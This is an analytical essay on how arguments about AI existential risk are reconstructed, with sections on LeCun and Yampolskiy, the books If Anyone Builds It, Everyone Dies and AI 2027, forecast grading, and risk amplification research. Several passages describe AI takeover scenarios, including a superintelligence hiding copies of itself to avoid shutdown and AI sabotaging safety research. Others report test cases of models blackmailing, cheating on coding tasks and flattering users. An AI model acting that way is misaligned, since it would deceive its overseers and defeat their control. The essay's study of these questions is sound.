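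To check the models, two doctoral students themselves extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, 11 of the 109 arguments only partly satisfied at least one student. In June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 newly extracted arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models represent the summaries fairly. But the students started from summaries that models had written, so they could easily have missed anything the summaries left out or distorted. The models also extracted almost twice as many arguments from the same 30 summaries the second time, which suggests that the count depends on how finely they divide what a guest says.

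The full set contains 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. An argument typically has five premises, and 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. That figure probably overstates how much speakers leave out, because some of the unstated premises are only intermediate steps. Six of the ten premises in Andreessen's argument are unstated, and one of them, that arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation, nearly repeats his conclusion.

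Guests gave an average of 5.85 premises for pessimistic conclusions and 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists felt they had to argue more thoroughly. The count includes intermediate steps and alternative routes to the same conclusion, so the difference doesn't show that pessimistic arguments depend on more premises all being true, and it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of all the premises.

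### Which premises the two sides dispute

The researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. For those pairs, they looked for premises that contradict each other. They called a contradiction a root if settling the others would not remove it.

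In the table, the first column of figures covers the whole podcast and the other two cover the pairs about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share left unstated | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

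Facts make up the largest share of the premises, but speakers disagree about them only half as often as that share would suggest, and about forecasts more than twice as often. Guests nearly always state their forecasts, so a listener can usually hear a disagreement about them. Causal premises cause the most root disagreements, but they are harder to follow because speakers leave about a third of them out. Someone listening to a debate about AI risk should probably pay most attention to how each speaker thinks one event would lead to the next.

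Some guests may have made different forecasts because they were interviewed years apart and had seen different AI systems. For example, the models compared the chemist Lee Cronin with Nick Bostrom, although their appearances are more than 300 episodes apart.

The low figure for values is the least convincing. Koçak and colleagues defend it by pointing out that their method recovers unstated values, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. But a model that fills in unstated values charitably will tend to supply ones nobody would dispute, such as that human extinction is bad, and these can't reveal a conflict between two speakers.

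A plausible unstated premise may not be the speaker's own. Feng and Hunter had a language model write two lines of reasoning from the same starting premise, one leading to the author's claim and the other to a neutral or opposite claim. In one example, an author looks forward to reading comments on articles and concludes that comment sections haven't failed. Feng and Hunter suggest that the missing premise is that the comments are a welcome distraction from work, although work doesn't appear in the author's premise or claim.

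Even a perfect reconstruction would cover only the reasons people give in public. A guest whose company profits from AI may have a reason for optimism that never comes up in the interview. One host chose all the guests, so the percentages may not hold for other debates about AI risk, such as those in parliaments.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

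The models found seven contradictions between the two arguments, three of them roots.

| Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems | AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent people |
| Causal | Many groups will build AI, so good systems can be turned against rogue ones | With existential risks there is no second chance |
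| Factual | Breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures | With existential risks there is no second chance |

The models traced the other four contradictions to the forecast. One is about which comparison fits AI. LeCun compares it to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. The other three are about whether developers can add safeguards step by step, whether they can reliably build in obedience, and whether better systems are safer.

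The researchers count two premises as contradictory only if they can't both be true. The two forecasts don't meet that test, because AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. The other two roots both rely on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. LeCun could accept that premise, since a disaster that humanity recovers from isn't existential, but he would deny that a failure could become existential before good systems or countermeasures stopped it. So the real disagreement seems to be about whether early failures will be small enough to survive and learn from, which isn't stated directly in either man's listed premises. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about the same thing when they discussed warning shots.

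Yampolskiy may also have left out a premise about values. His conclusion is about guarantees, and LeCun's is about managing risk. Airlines manage the risk of crashes without being able to guarantee that there will be none. To get from "no guarantee" to "too dangerous to build", Yampolskiy needs a premise about how much risk of extinction is acceptable. The two men may well disagree about that, although Koçak and colleagues say that their dispute isn't a clash of values because both consider extinction unacceptable.

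Yampolskiy has good reason to stress permanence. A 1% yearly chance of losing control for good would add up to a 63% chance over a century. LeCun would have to show that the yearly risk is far smaller or that it falls as designs improve. At 0.01% a year, the chance over a century would be about 1%.

This is only one pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration. But their two worker models, DeepSeek and Claude, traced contradictions about existential risk to the same premises only about 60% of the time, so other reconstructions may be just as debatable, and the broad pattern is more reliable than the diagnosis of any one dispute.

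### Arguments against the risk, in numbered premises

Swoboda and colleagues did a similar job by hand for three arguments that critics of AI risk make in the media. They wrote out the premises of each and then evaluated them. One, the checkpoints argument, goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their ability to switch it off.
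3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. It depends almost entirely on premise 3, because the first two premises only describe points at which something could happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version of the argument when he said "don't build one" about a malevolent, all-powerful computer.

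Swoboda and colleagues find two unstated assumptions in that advice: that people would recognize they were about to build a dangerous system, and that they would then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. They doubt the first because developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and the second because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works for that institute.) The companies' refusal is weaker evidence of what they would do after a serious accident.

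They reject the later checkpoints because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at almost everything. It could hack into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a fair answer to the argument as they wrote it, but a less capable system could also be dangerous, and it might still depend on human suppliers or fail to survive a shutdown. As with LeCun and Yampolskiy, much depends on whether the first dangerous systems will be weak enough to stop.

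The argument also looks stronger if people get several chances. Suppose that at each of the five checkpoints they have a 50% chance of noticing the danger and, if they do, a 50% chance of cooperating. Each checkpoint then works 25% of the time, and the chance that at least one works is 76% if they are independent. But commercial competition could cause all five to fail, so the real figure would be lower.

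The other two arguments have different weak points. The distraction argument, the claim about present harms that Hoes and Gilardi tested, could be true even if the risk is large. According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, so reducing those failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake counts as a failing, the premise is true of any technology and doesn't help us decide what to do.

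They say they were not trying to interpret particular critics exactly, and they don't attribute the premises to anyone. That is reasonable for testing an argument, but refuting premise 3 then doesn't refute everyone who has talked about checkpoints. A critic could reply that she meant only that some checkpoints would work.

### Whether listeners can supply the missing premise

A speaker who leaves out a premise relies on the audience to know it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Many arguments for AI risk use this idea to support the premise that a system with the wrong goals would seek power.

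Among those who knew the term well, 29% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", or methods of supervising systems more capable than people. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey doesn't establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. AI safety researchers, who were 9% of the sample, could also make up about a third of those who knew the term "scalable oversight". People can also accept a premise without knowing its name. About half the participants agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation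 and control, although only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

The survey included a more direct test. Each participant read one of four short passages, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that experts are skeptical because nobody has explained the premises to them. But only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

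Koçak and colleagues hope their reconstructions will help the public and policymakers understand these debates, even if the speakers never agree. They haven't tested whether seeing an argument's missing premises helps people judge it. A psychologist could give one group excerpts from the LeCun and Yampolskiy interviews, give another group the excerpts plus the list of premises, and ask both groups what the two men disagree about. A third group should get a list with one wrong premise, to test whether readers notice.

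## Two vivid accounts and the attempts to take them apart

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents much of its case through parables and fiction. Reviewers had to work out the premises for themselves, and they disagreed about what those were. *AI 2027*, published the same year, is also a story, but its events have dates, so people could check the early ones as those dates arrived.

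### The thesis, the arguments and the story of Sable

The book's thesis has more conditions than its title. *Book Review*, a mostly favorable summary, gives the thesis as the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current ...", everyone dies. The reviewer would add only the word "probably". The thesis leaves open whether anyone will build such a system, and whether people could build a safe one with better techniques.

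The book's main argument is that when developers reward an AI system for behaving well, many different drives could produce the same good behavior. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may come to care about bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and a much smarter version could pursue those things in ways its makers never wanted. A second argument is that engineers get only one try, because a system strong enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

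The parables illustrate these arguments. In the best known, evolution favored people who had more children, but people evolved drives such as a desire for sex and then invented contraception. The story is separate from the parables and takes up one of the book's three parts. In it, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which takes over.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, but it doesn't take many choices to make the whole story very unlikely. They claim to know the outcome better than the path to it, because they think many paths lead there. Similarly, you can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

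We know that strong chess programs beat people because people have lost to them many times. Nobody has played against a superintelligence, so the claim that most routes end in disaster needs a separate argument. One story that ends in disaster isn't enough to establish that claim, and for the same reason, finding a flaw in the story doesn't refute the claim.

Some parts of the story also matter more to its authors than others. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, and kept Sable's expansion slow so that readers could follow it. But they call the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, so critics have more reason to focus on the ending than on those other choices.

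A retelling of the story shows that the other details can be replaced. In the book, Sable has a human-like long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists both among the details the retelling changed, and suggests that stronger versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

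### Whether the parables replace the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book has no clearly stated premises and no theory that data could test. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, Barnett and his co-authors count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, and they find almost no empirical research. They compare the book's method to theology.

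Barnett and colleagues then find a premise to attack. The claim that engineers get only one try assumes a sharp line between systems too weak to resist control and systems too strong to stop. They expect a long period in between, when AI systems would be in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that period people could notice problems and fix them. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about roughly the same point when they discussed warning shots, so the premise is in the book, even if readers have to search for it.

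The charge that the theory is untestable is harder to assess, because Barnett and colleagues also say that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which users rarely if ever see. If so, the theory is testable and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting the theory whenever the evidence goes against them, and this may be what they mean by calling it untestable.

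The two sides also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior by real systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the drives look human. One commenter thought this missed the point, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. If the commenter is right, the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the claim that it is alien.

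The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a milder version of the complaint. He found the parables useful for intuition but thought they often stood in for arguments. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, disagrees. He thinks the book gives simple arguments and then illustrates them at length because the illustrations help newcomers most.

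Harms's best evidence is the barn passage. It doesn't mention evolution, yet the reviewer quoted it and then listed ways evolution differs from AI training, which addressed the parable but not the argument. However, the passage comes from the website, so the reviewer could still be right about the book. Harms also grants that the main text doesn't fully examine whether the differences between evolution and training weaken the comparison.

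One way to judge a parable is to remove it and see what is left. Without the comparison to evolution, the claim remains that many drives can produce the same behavior in training, which is something researchers can study. Another parable is weaker by this test. To explain why slow progress wouldn't make AI safe, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they roast their owners once mature. Without the dragons, little is left except the claim that slow progress wouldn't help, which is what the critics dispute.

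### Five stages and 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog also turned the case into a list, which Barnett and colleagues said was difficult to do. He named five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would do so if the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
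| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI causes a serious scare and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The last figure, 2.6%, is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. He considers that risk outrageous and wants the world to do much more about it, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is far higher.

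Harms accused the reviewer of the multiple-stage fallacy. The reviewer had expected this, and replied that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that Trump's nomination was different because success in the first few stages made success in the rest very likely. By contrast, he thinks researchers still have a good chance of finding something better even if ordinary training fails.

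Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes fine, but he doubts that the reviewer really imagined the earlier failures. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, yet one of the reviewer's reasons for optimism there is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which is that same kind of training. Harms would merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The total stays the same, but the reviewer has to ask whether he is really 91% sure that alignment will work.

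Harms also objects to the reviewer's remark that taking "the outside view" on each step, or judging it by general considerations instead of its details, leaves a lot of uncertainty. He answers with a parody in which someone splits the next hundred years into single years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each. Multiplying these chances gives humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the century.

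But Harms splits the fourth stage in the same way he warned against. For a scare to save humanity, he says, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quotes the reviewer's remark that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. The same doubts apply here, since a disaster that frightened governments enough to fight an AI would probably also make them willing to ban it. Even if the reviewer accepted one in three, his total would rise only to 4.4%.

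### What the stages exposed and what they left out

The list gave the two men specific stages to discuss, and they found they had understood several of them differently. Harms asked what period the first stage covered. The reviewer meant any time until the very distant future, and his 10% included a global ban. He had written that existing AI models are nice and friendly, but in conversation he said it was more that they "weren't agentic", meaning they didn't pursue goals of their own. Harms also asked for the smallest event that would count as a warning. The reviewer suggested a murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise.

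They still missed at least one misunderstanding. The reviewer had based the second stage on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Harms criticized that method at length. Another reader pointed out that the reviewer had probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms added a note admitting that much of his criticism might fail.

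His complaint about omitted routes is partly about how the reviewer divided up the risk. The 2.6% covers only AI that escapes human control. The reviewer separately put the chance of people using AI to kill or permanently disempower everyone at about 8%. Together these come to more than 10%, so anyone who quotes 2.6% as the reviewer's estimate of the risk from AI leaves out most of it. Harms names other routes that don't fit the stages well. People might gradually hand over power to stay competitive, or one rogue system might hold humanity hostage even though nearly all the others are safe.

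A deeper problem is that the five stages answer a different question from the one in the book's title. Harms points out that the book is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so the chance that nobody does shouldn't count against it. He would say the same about the chance that a scare leads to a ban. We can estimate how much this matters from the reviewer's own numbers.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
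|---|---|---|
| Will AI that escapes control kill or disempower everyone? | All five stages | 2.6% |
| Suppose people build superintelligence | Drop the first stage | 2.9% |
| Suppose also that no scare leads to a shutdown | Drop the fourth stage too | 7.2% |
| Suppose also that nobody finds better alignment methods | Drop the third stage too | 24% |

The last row comes closest to the thesis, which is limited to something like current techniques. An answer of 24% is still far from near-certainty, and the reviewer might have given other numbers if asked these questions directly. Some of his better methods also extend current ones, so the last row may leave out too much. But the two readings of the same five numbers differ ninefold, which is more than Harms could change the result by disputing the fourth stage.

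Harms separately argues that critics confuse the book's claim with its authors' confidence. He thinks non-experts shouldn't become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book, and that the pair's confidence comes from years of failed attempts to solve the problem. That is a sensible rule for readers, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose an unqualified title, so it seems fair for a reviewer to ask whether the book's argument supports it.

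Other reviewers divided the case differently. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, uses three parts, and Harms recommends two: whether people build superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if they do. When the original authors don't number their premises, each critic decides how many there are, and anyone who multiplies the premises' probabilities will get an answer that depends partly on that choice.

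### Why *AI 2027* is a story

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2027 its AI systems can do nearly all of its programming, and China has stolen the leading model. OpenBrain's systems then speed up their own development, and within about a year they are much better than the best people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and succeeds.

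In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains why AI 2027 is written as a story. Many people said that AI might take over, but he thought nobody had worked out realistically what that would look like. A concrete scenario lets others accept or reject each event. He also expected more people to finish a story than an abstract argument, and to find it more real.

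Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's specific goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any exact guess about them would be unlikely to be right. He and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in details that they knew were improbable.

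Choosing the most likely event for every month would have made their story unrealistically calm, and Lifland thinks it probably was too calm anyway. He imagines that some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%. A list of premises doesn't have this problem, because its author can say that something strange will happen without saying what.

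The second ending was partly meant to stop readers from thinking that the authors were sure of disaster. They tried for a while to write a happy ending in which people slowed down long enough to solve a hard alignment problem, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published ending, a few months happen to be enough. Their failure to write the longer version is some evidence that a long slowdown would be difficult, although it may also show the limits of what a few writers could imagine.

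### The attack on the timeline model

The story came with several appendices of forecasts. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the one on timelines in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He thought people took the project seriously because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research, but he didn't think the research deserved to be taken seriously.

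One of the two methods in the appendix used AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes with a given success rate. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

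4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

However large n gets, the answer never reaches 45 months, so the curve hits an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever horizon it starts from. When one Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most common date for a "superhuman coder" was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, so the starting horizon did affect the overall forecast, but a large part of the model did not depend on it.

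The same property makes a disagreement between the forecasters matter much less. One of them thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it needed ten years, which is 80 times longer. AI would take more than two years longer to meet Lifland's requirement with steady doubling, but only about eight months longer on the superexponential curve, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

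Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and agreed to make several changes. For example, the forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported the faster curve. titotal pointed out that if older models waited longer for release, progress measured by release dates would look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. His updated model also allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure, which the original had fixed. He defended the model as the least bad one available and thought publishing it let others improve on it.

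Others thought both men had a point. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but finds it too strict in places about how closely a model must match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also distrusted the superexponential curve and had set its probability to roughly zero when trying out the code.

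The attack's effect on the story is less clear. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timeline forecast fairly late, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast mainly explained their reasoning. They chose 2027 because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, although his median had moved later by the time they published. So the story could survive the model's failure only because the model had given it little support.

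### Grading the dates

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

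| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than what AI can do.

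Some of the scores also depend on what counts as the prediction. AI's time horizon on coding tasks grew at 66% of the pace shown in a graph the team had published, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches its milestone on the story's schedule. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research has a similar problem. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speedup, rather than how fast it was growing. This is much less of a problem for revenue figures.

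The authors graded themselves, which matters, but outsiders had also checked their claims. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* had already compared the early claims with events in the summer of 2025. A member of the team replied that their median forecasts by then ranged from about 2028 to 2033.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. Their forecasts also moved earlier. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

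Few premise lists allow this kind of check. Nobody could say that events were moving at 65% of the pace predicted by Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives or by the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because neither predicts a pace. A vivid story can therefore be more testable than an abstract premise, but only because of its dates and numbers. The story of Sable is just as vivid, and its authors say it isn't a prediction.

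Grading by pace is also forgiving, because if an event in the story happens late, the authors can slow the whole story down and keep its order. Their method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they haven't said in advance what would count as that. The narrow gap between the leading companies could be a small error, or it could matter a lot, since in the story a company with a large lead can slow down more safely.

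### From the early steps to the later ones

In 2021 Kokotajlo had already written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right. The exceptions it lists include American limits on chip exports and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy, which both came in 2022, years earlier than he predicted, and a wave of AI propaganda that never quite arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Kokotajlo published his predictions several years ahead of events, which makes them better evidence of skill than most forecasters can offer.

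How much this should change a reader's view of the later steps depends on what other people expected. Suppose she gives the story's general picture of AI a 10% chance of being right. If the events of 2025 were twice as likely under that picture as under its rivals, she should raise this to about 18%. If they were just as likely under its rivals, she should stay at 10%, however accurate the story was.

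The rivals made similar predictions on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect AI to take longer to match humans without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a weaker sign of how close AI is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Barnett and colleagues founded. A high benchmark score in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about which of them is right about the 2030s.

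The problem is worse for alignment. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that it could score benchmarks and revenue rigorously but had no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned. *AI 2027* illustrates the same problem, because its two endings share every event up to the committee's vote in 2027. If those events all happened on schedule, that would be strong evidence about how fast AI develops, but no evidence about which ending follows. Even in the happy ending, the company isn't sure that its systems are aligned when it starts to depend on them.

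## How dramatic accounts of AI risk spread

Many people who know of *AI 2027* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have probably read neither. They have heard about them from a friend, a podcast or a headline, each of which conveys only part of the original. Even the titles leave out the qualifications made in the text. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied what happens to such messages as they spread, mostly for dangers other than AI.

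### Amplified and muted risks

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. It uses an idea from communications theory, that news of a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, newspapers, activist groups, government agencies and circles of friends. Each station drops some of the message, strengthens or weakens the rest, and sends on a new version. People's reactions then have consequences of their own. The radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation and more public opposition, at enormous cost to the nuclear industry.

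Stations can also mute a risk. The paper's examples include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which worried people less than the evidence warranted. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), notes that muting is as common as amplification, although most research is about amplification. It describes work on the American opioid crisis, which became a national emergency partly because the public reacted so little to the warning signs before 2011.

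The 1988 paper claims that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. It also claims that an elaborate account of the reasoning can distract people from whether its assumptions are accurate. Both claims apply directly to arguments about AI. If the second is right, a list of premises can also mislead, because a reader who is busy checking that each step follows from the last may forget to ask whether the first premise is true.

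The framework is hard to test, however, because we can call a rise in concern about AI amplification and a fall attenuation. Some critics think it is useful only for describing a scare after it has happened, and Kasperson and colleagues themselves call it a framework, not a theory. They also deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, so by their account "amplified" doesn't mean "exaggerated".

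### How a belief can snowball

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a more specific mechanism. In an availability cascade, people express a belief, which makes it come to mind more easily for others, who then find it more plausible and repeat it. Two motives drive the process. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what others say to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think.

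Intelligent people can act on either motive. Suppose about a hundred people take turns saying whether an AI takeover story is plausible. Each has read something that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and each hears all the earlier answers. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes too, even if her own reading points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next person should rely on her own reading.

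The group settles on the wrong answer if two people in such a pair are both misled (0.4 × 0.4, or 16%) before two are both right (0.6 × 0.6, or 36%). The chance of that is 16/52, or 31%. If all hundred had written down an answer before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The group has the same evidence in both cases, but in the cascade it leaves nearly all of it unused.

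Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may work for a company, a charity or a government, or act independently, and their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. Environmental groups publicize disasters to get tighter regulation, and companies publicize huge damages awards to get weaker liability laws. Kuran and Sunstein also say that such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss long-ignored problems.

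The theory therefore gives little reason to reject any particular warning. Marc Andreessen, whose objection to extinction warnings relied on several unstated premises, writes in his blog post *Availability Cascades* that you can't judge a topic's importance by whether it has caused a cascade or by how large the cascade is. He has a stake in the AI debate as a technology investor, but he is right about this, so nobody can dismiss the risk of extinction just because talk of it has snowballed.

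### From person to person

In a transmission chain, one person reads about a subject and tells a second person, who tells a third, and so on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) was the first study to use this method to examine how perceptions of risk spread. It used 15 chains with an average of ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed the chemical with the second person.

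Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, 13 of them reached the next conversation, and 3 reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The conversations also diverged, ending up on Greenpeace protests in one chain and breastfeeding in another.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to curves the researchers fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones were left by the tenth person. Listeners also moved toward the tone of what they heard. The researchers' model of this is

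new view = old view + s × (tone of message − old view),

where views and tone run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous) and s is about 0.45. Someone at 0.65 who hears a message in which 85% of the opinions are negative moves to 0.74.

Alarming information may have spread in these chains partly because the people in them were already fairly worried about chemicals, at 0.65 on average. Those who saw less danger in triclosan tended to cut the alarming parts, though the correlation was weak (0.25). The researchers also measured people's views of triclosan after the conversations, so some people may have formed their view from what they had just said. In computer simulations, a chain of like-minded people eventually turned even a neutral message into one that matched their original opinion. A warning about AI might therefore become more alarming as it passes through a group that already fears AI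 and less alarming in a group of enthusiasts.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether the way information changes as people pass it on depends on how frightening the subject is. Their 154 participants passed written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person on one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person on the other also read the original documents.

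Across the whole chain, an average of 74% of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded risks turn negative more quickly. Their evidence for a difference in speed is weak, because the two topics did not differ significantly in how they changed along the chain (p = .62). People's own sense of danger also rose equally for both topics, by about 13 points out of 100.

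Rereading the documents made messages more accurate but did less to make them balanced. In the sixth person's message, the rate of distortion was 20% with the documents and 61% without them. For nuclear power, the share of negative statements stayed well above its starting level with or without the documents. Jagiello and Hills call the documents ineffectual in reducing bias, but they had only seven messages of each kind to compare, too few to rule out a useful effect. People who already knew more about the subject changed their opinions less.

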